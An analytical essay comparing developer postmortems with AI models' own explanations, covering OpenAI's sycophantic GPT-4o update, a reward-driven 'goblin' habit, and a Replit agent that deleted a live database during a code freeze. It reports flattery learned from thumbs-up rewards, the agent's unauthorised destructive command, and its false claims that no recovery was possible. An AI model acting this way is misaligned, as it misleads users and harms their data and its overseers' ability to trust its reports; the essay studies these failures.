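# Developer postmortems compared with AI models' own accounts of the same failures

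## What a developer can check and what a model can see

When an AI product fails, people often end up with two explanations. One is a postmortem: a written account, by the people who run the system, of what failed, why, and what they will change. The other is the model's own account, meaning whatever the model answers when someone asks it what went wrong. The two can conflict on simple matters of fact. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database and told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. He got the data back anyway, as Fortune (2025) reported. (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands or editing files.)

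Much of the disagreement arises because developers and models have access to different information. A developer can check training records, server data and code, while a model can read only the text in its context when it writes a reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists what counts towards the context: the developer's instructions, every message so far, tool results, attached documents and tool descriptions. The list does not include the training data, which shaped the model but which it cannot go back and check.

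### Five places a fault can enter

Take one reply and follow it from training to the user's screen.

Training happens before the user types anything, usually long before. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later part of training, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scored kind more likely. If a reward signal favours the wrong thing, the model picks up a bad habit, and the developer keeps the evidence of how that happened.

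OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's staff noticed that the mentions clustered in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. They then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. A user's conversation contained at most the goblin mentions, and none of these figures. OpenAI later added an instruction about goblins to Codex, its coding agent, and that instruction did appear in the model's context. A model could infer from it that somebody wanted fewer goblins, but not that a reward had produced them.

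The trained model then runs on a serving stack, the servers, chips and software that run it and pick each word it outputs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, about faults that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025, explains that the model calculates a probability for each possible next word and the software draws one at random. A fault at this stage can spoil a reply even though the model hasn't changed since training. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and nothing in the text revealed it. Another put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The model could read those characters on the next turn, but nothing in the conversation showed the faulty server setting that caused them.

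Unlike the model, Anthropic had a history of its software changes and telemetry, the measurements a developer collects from running systems. But its privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, so the people with access to the servers could not freely look at the bad answers.

The developer places a system prompt, a block of instructions, before the user's first message. This is the easiest place for the model to inspect because the text appears word for word in its context. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding product, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Engineers discovered the harm when they deleted lines from the prompt and re-ran tests, one of which showed a 3% drop, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A model could have quoted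 the line, but it could not have learned the size of the drop from the conversation alone.

The harness is the program around the model that builds its context, runs its tools, and keeps or drops its earlier reasoning. The software blogger Willison (2026) blamed the harness, not the models, for Claude Code's problems that spring. The harness matters a great deal for "why" questions because it handles reasoning text, which a model writes before its answer. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, the user receives either a summary of this text written by a different model or nothing, and no setting returns the raw text. Recent Claude models keep all their earlier reasoning from turn to turn by default, while older ones keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. In the multi-step example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the reasoning disappears after each step. So a model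 that has to explain its last action may see the action without the reasoning that led to it, roughly as the user does.

Other material can drop out as well. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that replaces old tool results with a placeholder before the prompt reaches Claude, while the customer's own program keeps the full history. A related feature, compaction, replaces the entire history with a summary. The session log, the stored record of a conversation and its tool calls, can therefore include material the model no longer had when it answered, and it can also lack reasoning text the model did have. The developer is better placed to work out what the model had. For instance, when a customer chooses to drop reasoning blocks that no longer fit an altered conversation, Anthropic sends back a list of the dropped blocks, but the model doesn't receive those blocks.

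The last place a fault can lie is the environment an agent works in, including its permissions. After the July 2025 deletion, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, and that this "should never be possible". By that description, the development and production databases were not properly separated, and Replit's remedy was to separate them automatically. Whoever runs the platform holds the records of such a fault, such as access settings and backups. The agent sees its own commands and their output, so it is often well placed to state what it did, but it does not see a backup it never looked for. Replit's *Data recovery* page now explains how to recover both kinds of database, but an agent that has not read this somewhere has to guess.

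A database rollback restores a database to an earlier saved state. A model rollback is a different repair, in which the developer replaces a released model with an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

### How much of the fault reaches the model

To judge a model's account of a failure, a reader needs to know how much of the fault was in the model's context. The context may contain the cause, only a symptom, or neither.

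Some causes are in the model's context, such as Claude Code's word limit or a destructive command that an agent ran and can still read. Models have the best chance of identifying these causes, though they may still not mention them. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) took wrong claims from agents' own reasoning and presented them word for word as if they came from another source, such as the user or a tool. The agents then named and rejected the claims far more often. They were able to check the claims, and often worked out the right answer silently, but they rarely pointed out an error when it was in their own reasoning.

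A model that sees the stray Thai characters in its output can tell that something is wrong, but it has to infer the cause. Researchers have tested this kind of inference with temperature, a setting in the serving stack that controls how random the choice of words is and that the model cannot see directly. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comşa and Shanahan (2025) had a model write a short passage and then judge from it whether its temperature was high or low. It judged correctly at both settings, and they counted this as a modest form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, comparing the test to handing a patient a thermometer and asking if he has a fever. They found that four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for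 a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than another model's. These were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result is what one would expect if a model that sees only a symptom is in the same position as any other reader of the text.

Some faults can't be identified from the conversation alone. If a misrouted request produces a slightly worse answer, the conversation contains that answer but no sign of the misrouting.

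An invisible cause is one that left no record in the context from which the model gave its account. The definition covers both the misrouted request and the cause of the Thai characters, since the characters are a symptom and not a record of what produced them. Because the definition depends on the context, the same cause may become visible if the model is given logs or source code. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the relevant code repositories, the model found a bug in Claude Code that the company's human reviewers had missed, though Opus 4.6 did not find it.

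Training might leave a disposition that a model can describe without having read about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts work in which models trained to take risks described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), however, training made models follow a rule far more often but report it less. Even a model that correctly calls itself risk-seeking has not thereby identified the reward that caused this disposition.

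### Comparing the accounts claim by claim

Comparing the two accounts claim by claim works better than asking which one is right as a whole, because a model can be right about its actions and wrong about everything else. The claims cover what happened, why it happened, and what can be done about it. Each is marked as confirmed, contradicted, or not addressed by the other account.

In the Replit case, different claims in the agent's account get different marks. The agent said it had deleted the data, and Masad confirmed that. Its claim about recovery was wrong. It also said that it had "panicked", which Masad's statement does not address, so that claim is unsupported but not refuted. The marks also apply to postmortems, which may name a cause that the model never mentioned. The grades of visibility help to show whether the model could have mentioned it.

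Two accounts that agree about why an agent failed can't establish the cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the agent to a point before the failure, changing only the suspected part of the history, and letting it run on. The restoration also needs to be checked. In their own trial, which used a fixed script in place of a model, they saved 24 states and restored them into copies that matched by checksum. With a 5% chance of random tool failure, 9 of the 24 copies still ran differently from the original, and with a 20% chance, 20 did. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its stream of random numbers. When the researchers saved and restored that too, all 24 matched the original run.

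Few explanations of real incidents come near this standard, and postmortems vary a lot. Anthropic's engineers took a similar approach when they deleted lines from the prompt, since they changed one thing and measured again. OpenAI's goblin explanation is based on comparing outputs and scores, and the company wrote only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the nerdy training. A model that explains its behavior from its own transcript is doing the kind of reading that Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn about.

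### Weak points on both sides

Models' accounts of public failures survive mostly as screenshots. For example, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, a Replit customer, made the Replit agent's confession public by posting images of it on X (SFist, 2025). A screenshot shows an answer and perhaps the question before it, but rarely the system prompt or what the harness had removed. People also tend to post the striking answers.

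People often ask models leading questions about their failures. Tom's Hardware reported that the Replit agent, when asked to score its own bad behaviour on a data catastrophe scale, gave itself 95 out of 100. Anyone who asks for such a score has already assumed that there was a catastrophe and that the agent was responsible. In calmer conditions, models' answers can be slanted in their own favour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how often they would do various harmful things. The models' predictions for themselves were 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than their predictions for AI agents in general. A model's confession or denial should therefore not count for much on its own.

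The problem with postmortems, by contrast, is that the company has an interest in how they read. Adaptive Capacity Labs, an incident analysis consultancy, argues that public write-ups are mainly meant to restore customers' confidence. Engineers write the internal versions for each other, but the public versions often pass through legal or public relations staff. Public versions also very rarely link to earlier incidents, and they cover only a selection of what went wrong.

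None of that makes the postmortems false, but some statements in them deserve more trust than others. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic says it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. That may well be true, but it protects the company, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic also admits there that its own tests failed to pick up the decline users were reporting, which is easier to trust because a company gains little by making up such a failure.

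## OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it praised people and agreed with them whether or not they deserved it. OpenAI traced the problem to training, so ChatGPT had very little information for explaining the flattery when someone asked about it.

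### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o just got an upgrade that everyone immediately hated* (2025) reproduces the release note, which described "subtle changes" that made the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations. Over the weekend, users filled social media with examples of its sycophancy. When one user presented a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick", ChatGPT called it genius. According to the title of a Reddit post that Willison (2025) picked out as a favourite in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also advised putting $30,000 into the business. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and ChatGPT replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI later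 acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI's staff watched the usage data and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, they changed the system prompt as a quick fix. On April 28, they began rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI published a short explanation on the night of April 29 and a much fuller one on May 2.

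On April 22, two days before the release began, *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users already found GPT-4o too eager to please, and dated the problem to an update of March 27. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". But OpenAI's account of what went wrong in training covers only the April 25 update. It may explain why the flattery got so much worse that weekend without explaining where it started, and OpenAI may have gone back to a version that users had already found too flattering.

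### OpenAI's explanation changed within a week

The earliest explanation came from the OpenAI researcher Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote after the Sunday night repair that the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted the system message, also called a system prompt, from before and after the repair, and Willison (2025) set the two versions side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

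OpenAI said that the line about the user's vibe hadn't caused the problem and that the new prompt was a stopgap until the rollback was complete. Other observers pointed out that the line had been in the prompt long before the flattery began. Before OpenAI's statement, people had thought the line was the cause, and Willison had decided to believe this too because OpenAI hadn't denied it.

By then OpenAI had shifted its explanation to training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post of April 29, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It said that "as a result" the model drifted towards supportive but insincere replies. OpenAI stated this single cause without hedging. The post does not explain how the update got through testing, and Willison called it "relatively thin".

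The May 2 post is far more detailed but less certain. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, "may have played a part" in combination. It "believe[d]" the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison much preferred this version and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage.

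OpenAI's two posts about the update give slightly different accounts of how it used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. On April 29, OpenAI described feedback from these buttons as part of how it normally teaches its models. In a fuller post on May 2, it said the update had introduced a reward signal based on them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the May 2 post, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who took this to be the first time the company had used such a reward. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the feedback in some other way, but the company didn't explain the difference.

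### How several good changes could produce flattery

OpenAI often makes many small adjustments to its training process, tests each one independently, and then combines them in a single model. The candidate changes for the April update, which included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data, had each passed a test individually, but their combination was new.

The update included, among other changes, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each signal that scores a model's replies in training has a weight, so adding a new one reduces the existing signals' share of the total, even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI suspects that its primary signal lost influence in roughly this way.

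The new signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a person can click thumbs-up because a reply was right or because it was pleasant. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) cites a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, as happens with the thumbs buttons. Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks and that GPT-4o then learned to produce whatever the predictor scored highly, whether or not it helped anyone.

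An invented example shows how little it might take. Suppose that a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and that the model can write either a frank reply or a flattering one. The frank reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback. The flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are:

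- frank reply: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering reply has the higher total once 0.7*w* is greater than 0.2, which happens when *w* passes about 0.29.

| Weight on user feedback (invented) | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

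The primary signal scores the frank reply higher in every row. A developer who inspected that signal alone would correctly find it working as before, but it has too little weight in the last two rows.

The same numbers can show how two changes that each look beneficial alone could cause flattery together. If one team adds a feedback signal with a weight of 0.20, and another adds a signal with a weight of 0.15 that happens to give these two replies the same scores as the first, the frank reply still wins with either change alone. With both, the combined weight is 0.35, and the flattering reply wins by 0.705 to 0.66. The example shows only that this is possible, and OpenAI has not reported that its other changes worked this way.

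The rollback is fairly strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the surge in sycophancy, but it can't separate the effects of the individual changes because it removed them all at once. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the results. The company described no such run and published no reward weights. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the AI developer John Pressman complains that outsiders had too little detail to tell a simple deployment mistake from something much worse. OpenAI's hedges seem about right given the evidence it published.

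Some people didn't believe that the flattery was an accident. Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, argued that OpenAI wanted flattery that users wouldn't notice and had overdone it. Romero relied partly on Mikhail Parakhin, who once led Microsoft's Bing and had written that people are "ridiculously sensitive" to honest opinions about themselves and that some training towards sycophancy is needed. Romero inferred from this that OpenAI had told the people who rate its replies to encourage sycophancy, but a remark by someone from a different company is weak evidence for that. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users the behaviour was unintended, though she had an obvious interest in that answer. Lambert, who had talked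 to people doing this kind of training at several companies, also thought it was an error and not an attempt to keep users hooked.

### Why the tests passed

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which ran the model on prepared sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so they weren't aimed at cases such as an ordinary user showing ChatGPT a bad business plan.

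None of OpenAI's pre-launch checks specifically measured sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited it. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models mirroring their users and emotional reliance on a model, but it had not made that work part of the launch process. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, welcomed its plain admission that it had not tested for sycophancy and hoped it would now write tests for every goal in the Spec.

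OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a company gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The users who got the new GPT-4o seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data it had just added to the training rewards. A model trained to collect thumbs-ups will do well on a test that counts them, even if it gets them by flattering users, so the A/B tests were a poor check for sycophancy.

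The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested another reason, which Nolan quotes. A flattering answer probably wins when a user compares two answers side by side, but people get sick of flattery when every answer contains it. Piper compared this to New Coke, the reformulated drink that Coca-Cola's customers rejected in 1985. Her guess fits OpenAI's first explanation, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It remains a guess because OpenAI released no figures showing how users' opinions changed over time.

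Before each launch, OpenAI's expert testers talk to the new model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Some testers reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these vague doubts against good quantitative results and decided to launch. On May 2, it called that decision "the wrong call".

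Lambert found the decision easy to understand, since a release like this involves something like hundreds of measurements, and researchers and engineers have spent their careers learning to trust measurements over hunches. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* is much harsher and proposes giving testers a veto, so that if they think something is off, the company has to find out why before it can launch. OpenAI promised something close to this. It would treat problems of personality and honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B tests looked good, and it would add tests for sycophancy. The same commentary points out that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data as a reward.

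OpenAI's account of overriding its own experts deserves more trust than its account of the reward signals. It was reporting its own meetings and test results rather than inferring a cause, and the admission makes the company look bad.

### What ChatGPT answered when people asked

Few of ChatGPT's own explanations from that week are on record, though users posted many of its flattering replies. The best-documented explanation is in a BGR article published on the morning of Monday, April 28. Its writer, Chris Smith, who hadn't used ChatGPT much over the weekend, asked GPT-4o about the complaints.

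ChatGPT at first denied the problem, describing itself as "tuned to be professional, polite, and constructive" but also able to be direct and factual. It said Smith could point out any answer that seemed sycophantic and get a version without the flattery. Smith then told it to search the web for what people were saying. It found the complaints, and when he asked again, it agreed that an overly sycophantic ChatGPT was a real problem. Smith did not report ChatGPT giving a cause in either answer.

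OpenAI confirmed in its posts that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, which contradicts ChatGPT's denial. But Smith's conversation may not have contained any flattery. ChatGPT also had no access to other people's conversations or to an earlier version of itself for comparison, so the accurate answer would have been that it couldn't tell whether it had become more sycophantic.

Smith's article appeared some hours after OpenAI had changed the system prompt as a stopgap, so ChatGPT may already have had the new instructions to "be direct" and "maintain professionalism" in its context when it answered him. In its denial, ChatGPT called itself professional and capable of being direct. Chatbots often use such words about themselves, so this could be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect if the model was restating its instructions as a description of its behaviour.

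ChatGPT came closest to discussing its training when it claimed that it was "tuned" to be constructive. This describes what OpenAI wanted accurately enough, since the Model Spec asks for constructive feedback and for a model that behaves like "a firm sounding board". But it was wrong about what training had produced.

Its suggested remedy is a little better supported. OpenAI wrote that the new system prompt had reduced much of the harm, so instructions did help, but the company still needed a rollback. Jang told Reddit users that system prompts are too blunt to control something as delicate as polite disagreement. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) also reports Adler's concern that a developer who tells a model not to flatter people may end up teaching it to avoid flattery only when they would notice.

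ChatGPT changed its answer after the web search, which shows that it could report the problem once the public complaints were in its context. It doesn't show that the model had any self-knowledge. Because the fault was excessive agreement, a reader also can't tell whether ChatGPT changed its answer because of the complaints or to agree with a user who had raised the subject twice.

Other evidence is weaker still. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user recalled ChatGPT saying that helpfulness was one of its "primary directives" and that it was trying to work out what this meant for human psychology. The user paraphrased the answer and included neither the question nor the full reply. Even if the user remembered it correctly, the answer doesn't explain the update. OpenAI had wanted its models to be helpful all along, so that aim can't by itself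 account for a sudden change.

ChatGPT could read its system prompt, the conversation so far, and any stored memories the product had placed in its context. Those memories may have been part of the cause for some users. It had no access to the reward weights, the A/B results, the testers' doubts or the decision to launch anyway. Experiments have found that models can sometimes describe dispositions they acquired in training, so ChatGPT could perhaps have reported that it tended to agree with people too much. But it could only have guessed at the role of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons until OpenAI published its explanation and ChatGPT could look it up.

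If a user had asked ChatGPT on Saturday why it was flattering everyone, it could have quoted the old system prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe. The quotation would have been accurate and the explanation persuasive, but by OpenAI's later account the explanation would have been wrong. Nobody seems to have documented ChatGPT giving this explanation. Several people did give it after reading the prompt, and McLaughlin, who worked at OpenAI, had also publicly blamed the system prompt.

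### The goblin habit

A year later, OpenAI published the account described earlier of why its models kept mentioning goblins. The cause was again a fault in the training rewards, but this one was harmless, and OpenAI investigated it in more depth.

In November 2025, after complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "gremlin" had risen by 52% since the launch and use of "goblin" had risen more, but nobody was very alarmed. The numbers rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff traced two-thirds of the "goblin" mentions to the "Nerdy" personality, whose users got about 78 times as many per response as other users.

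For these users, the model could see part of the cause. The Nerdy system prompt told it to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. OpenAI thought this partly explained the quirkiness, but the portion of the prompt it published doesn't mention goblins. The rest of the cause was in training, where the reward for the Nerdy style favoured mentions of creatures.

That did not explain the third of goblin mentions that appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked the model's outputs during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both. It had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the habit had apparently spread. OpenAI proposes that a feedback loop spread it. The reward favours a playful style, some playful outputs contain goblins, and developers reuse the model's outputs as examples in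 later training, which makes the next model more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many that contained goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting in ChatGPT, but it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, the result looked more like a goblin.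 Because GPT-5.5 still had the habit, OpenAI resorted to the goblin instruction in Codex, which also banned other listed creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

This evidence is better than what OpenAI gave for the sycophancy update. It includes a comparison of outputs for the same tasks, measurements of the habit with and without the suspected prompt, and published figures. But it doesn't include a later model trained from the start without the faulty reward.

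OpenAI's post includes no explanation of the habit from the models themselves, so the company's account can't be compared with theirs. OpenAI's staff did use Codex in the investigation to compare training outputs, which led them to the Nerdy reward. Codex could help because, unlike a model chatting with a user, it had access to those outputs.

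## The Replit database deletion of July 2025

When users asked ChatGPT about its flattery, it could not look up the training fault that caused it. The Replit agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database in July 2025 was better placed to explain its failure because, by its own account, it had run the command that did the damage. The agent eventually named the command, but it also falsely told Lemkin that his data could not be recovered, which was the claim that mattered most to him.

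### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. That July he was trying "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app in ordinary language and an AI agent writes it. Replit supplied the agent, database and hosting. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) follows his posts as they go from delighted to angry. On July 12 he wrote about building a prototype in a few hours. By July 17 he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, but he said he wasn't mad about it and called Replit the most addictive app he had used since he was a kid.

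The agent ran on Anthropic models. It had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4 before the deletion for cost and performance reasons, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

Lemkin wanted a web app built around a database of business contacts. He told the agent to observe a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. Instructions in the project's replit.md file also required it to get explicit permission before making changes and to show every proposed change first. When Lemkin came back to the project, the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies were gone. He announced this on X on July 18. According to heise online, he later clarified that although the data was real, the app was only a demo and he had lost around 100 hours of work.

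The agent told him he couldn't restore anything, but he tried the rollback anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces.

Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly on July 20. He admitted the deletion and wrote that Replit had backups and a one-click restore for a project's entire state, and that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

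News reports often combine this incident with a second one. In a LinkedIn video, Lemkin described other errors by the agent, including a database of 4,000 fictional people. Nobody has published anything that connects those invented records to the deletion, which removed real ones. It is also unclear which incident Lemkin meant in his best-known complaint, that he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register quotes this complaint from the video right after his description of the fictional people, while the later write-up on the company's own site, SaaStr, links the warnings to the code freeze.

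### The command and the "panic"

The agent's first explanation didn't mention any command. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent telling Lemkin that the database "appears empty" and that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". Later the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze and deletes entire company* reports that Lemkin also asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action ...", and that the agent agreed and listed its offences.

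Its claims compare with the other evidence like this:

| The agent's claim | Other evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| It deleted the database during a freeze, without permission | Masad confirmed the deletion, and Lemkin had ordered the freeze | Confirmed |
| The command was npm run db:push | Masad named no command | Not addressed |
| It panicked on seeing empty results | Masad named no motive | Not addressed |
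| Replit's rollback did not cover databases | The rollback restored the data | Contradicted |
| It had destroyed all database versions | The rollback restored the data | Contradicted |
| There were no automatic backups | Masad wrote that Replit had backups | Contradicted |

The first explanation may have been evasive, but the agent may also have had no record of the deletion. The explanation's wording suggests that Lemkin had logged in again after a break. If the harness had started a fresh context by then, the agent would have seen an empty database and no trace of the command that emptied it, and "something happened" would have been a fair report. If the command was still in its context, the agent left out the most important fact it had. Outsiders can't tell which happened because, as The Stack pointed out, Lemkin published screenshots rather than the whole session.

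The later admission is more useful because anyone with the session log could check it. The command `npm run db:push` runs whatever the project has stored under the name "db:push". In apps of this sort, that is usually a tool that changes the database's tables to match the ones the code expects. If the code no longer mentions a table, the tool can delete it and all its rows, which isn't apparent from the command's name. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Replit AI Deletes the Company’s Entire Database and Lies About it*, the agent also said it had assumed the push would be safe.

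Believing the command was harmless is a different explanation from panic, and it would need a different fix. A developer can make a hasty agent stop and ask, but stopping to think may not help an agent that believes a dangerous command is harmless, because it will still believe that afterwards. The agent gave both reasons, and both could be true, but the only evidence for either is its own account.

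The order of events is also odd. The agent said it ran the command because the database looked empty, but if the database was already empty, the command can't have emptied it. The agent's queries may have failed, or it may have queried the wrong table, and the push then removed data that was still there. An earlier change may instead have already removed the data. Or the agent may have seen the empty database only afterwards, when Lemkin came back, and then mistakenly given it as a reason for running the command. The phrase "the database appears empty" was in the conversation by the time the agent had to explain itself, so it could have drawn on that phrase. The published evidence doesn't establish which of these happened.

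The agent said it acted because it panicked. The session log records commands and outputs but not reasons, so it would support that claim only in the weaker sense that the agent acted quickly and without asking. Reasoning text from just before the command might have helped, for example if it showed the agent considering whether to ask and deciding not to, but nobody has published any.

The agent also misstated, or at least exaggerated, how much work it had destroyed. "I destroyed months of your work in seconds," it wrote, in a message quoted in Futurism's *Oops, AI Did It Again*. Lemkin had been using Replit for about nine days. He may have spent longer gathering the contacts, but "months" seems to reflect the tone of the confession more than the time spent on the project.

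### What a rollback could restore

Replit had spent months advertising ways to recover a database. In March 2025, its *Secure vibe coding made simple* mentioned seven days of version history for databases. In May, its *Safe Vibe Coding* announced App History, a timeline of all an app's saved versions.

Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases, described the mechanism on its blog that month. Soto wrote in *Replit App History* (2025) that Replit's earlier rollback restored only code, but that each saved version, or checkpoint, would now include the state of the database. Neon keeps a record of all changes to the data, typically for up to seven days. When a user goes back to a checkpoint, Replit requests a "branch" from Neon, which is the database as it stood at that checkpoint, and replaces the current database with it. Neon can supply the branch almost immediately because it points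 to the right moment in its record instead of copying the data.

If an agent empties the tables at 5 p.m., the record gains one more change and still contains the 2 p.m. version. So a command like db:push, which works inside the current database, should not have been able to destroy all the earlier versions.

Replit's documentation did not always make clear whether rollbacks affected databases. The changelog entry *May 16, 2025* (2025) promised "time travel" through a project's history and help recovering from mistakes, but it didn't mention database contents. The Stack quoted a clearer line from the quick-start guide, stating that a rollback discards later edits "as well as any database changes", and thought Lemkin should have read the guide before believing the agent.

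The rollback restored Lemkin's live data, although the same guide described it as affecting the "entire development environment", which a careful reader might have taken to exclude live data. His development and live versions presumably shared one database, which would explain both how the agent could wipe the live records and how an ordinary rollback could restore them.

Replit has since separated the two, and the answer to Lemkin's question has changed. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback now leaves the database as it is unless the user selects it, and restoring live data takes a different tool. Replit keeps seven days of history for that purpose on its Core plan. An agent would now be right to tell a customer that the rollback feature doesn't cover live data, as long as it also mentioned the other tool.

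The agent's claim that a rollback could not restore the data was wrong in July 2025, but it was a sensible guess. In most software projects, rolling back code does not affect the data, and the same had been true of Replit's rollback until that spring. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, the same month that the restore feature, App History, came out, so the model had probably learned little or nothing about the feature in training. Masad's remark about missing documents fits this explanation, since nobody had told the agent about the feature either.

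The missing documents don't explain why the agent sounded so sure. Without them, it could still have written that it knew of no way to restore the data and that Lemkin should ask Replit. They are an even poorer explanation for its claim to have destroyed every version of the database, since there it was reporting its own actions rather than guessing about a product. The two claims also conflict, because if Replit kept no versions of the database, the agent could not have destroyed any.

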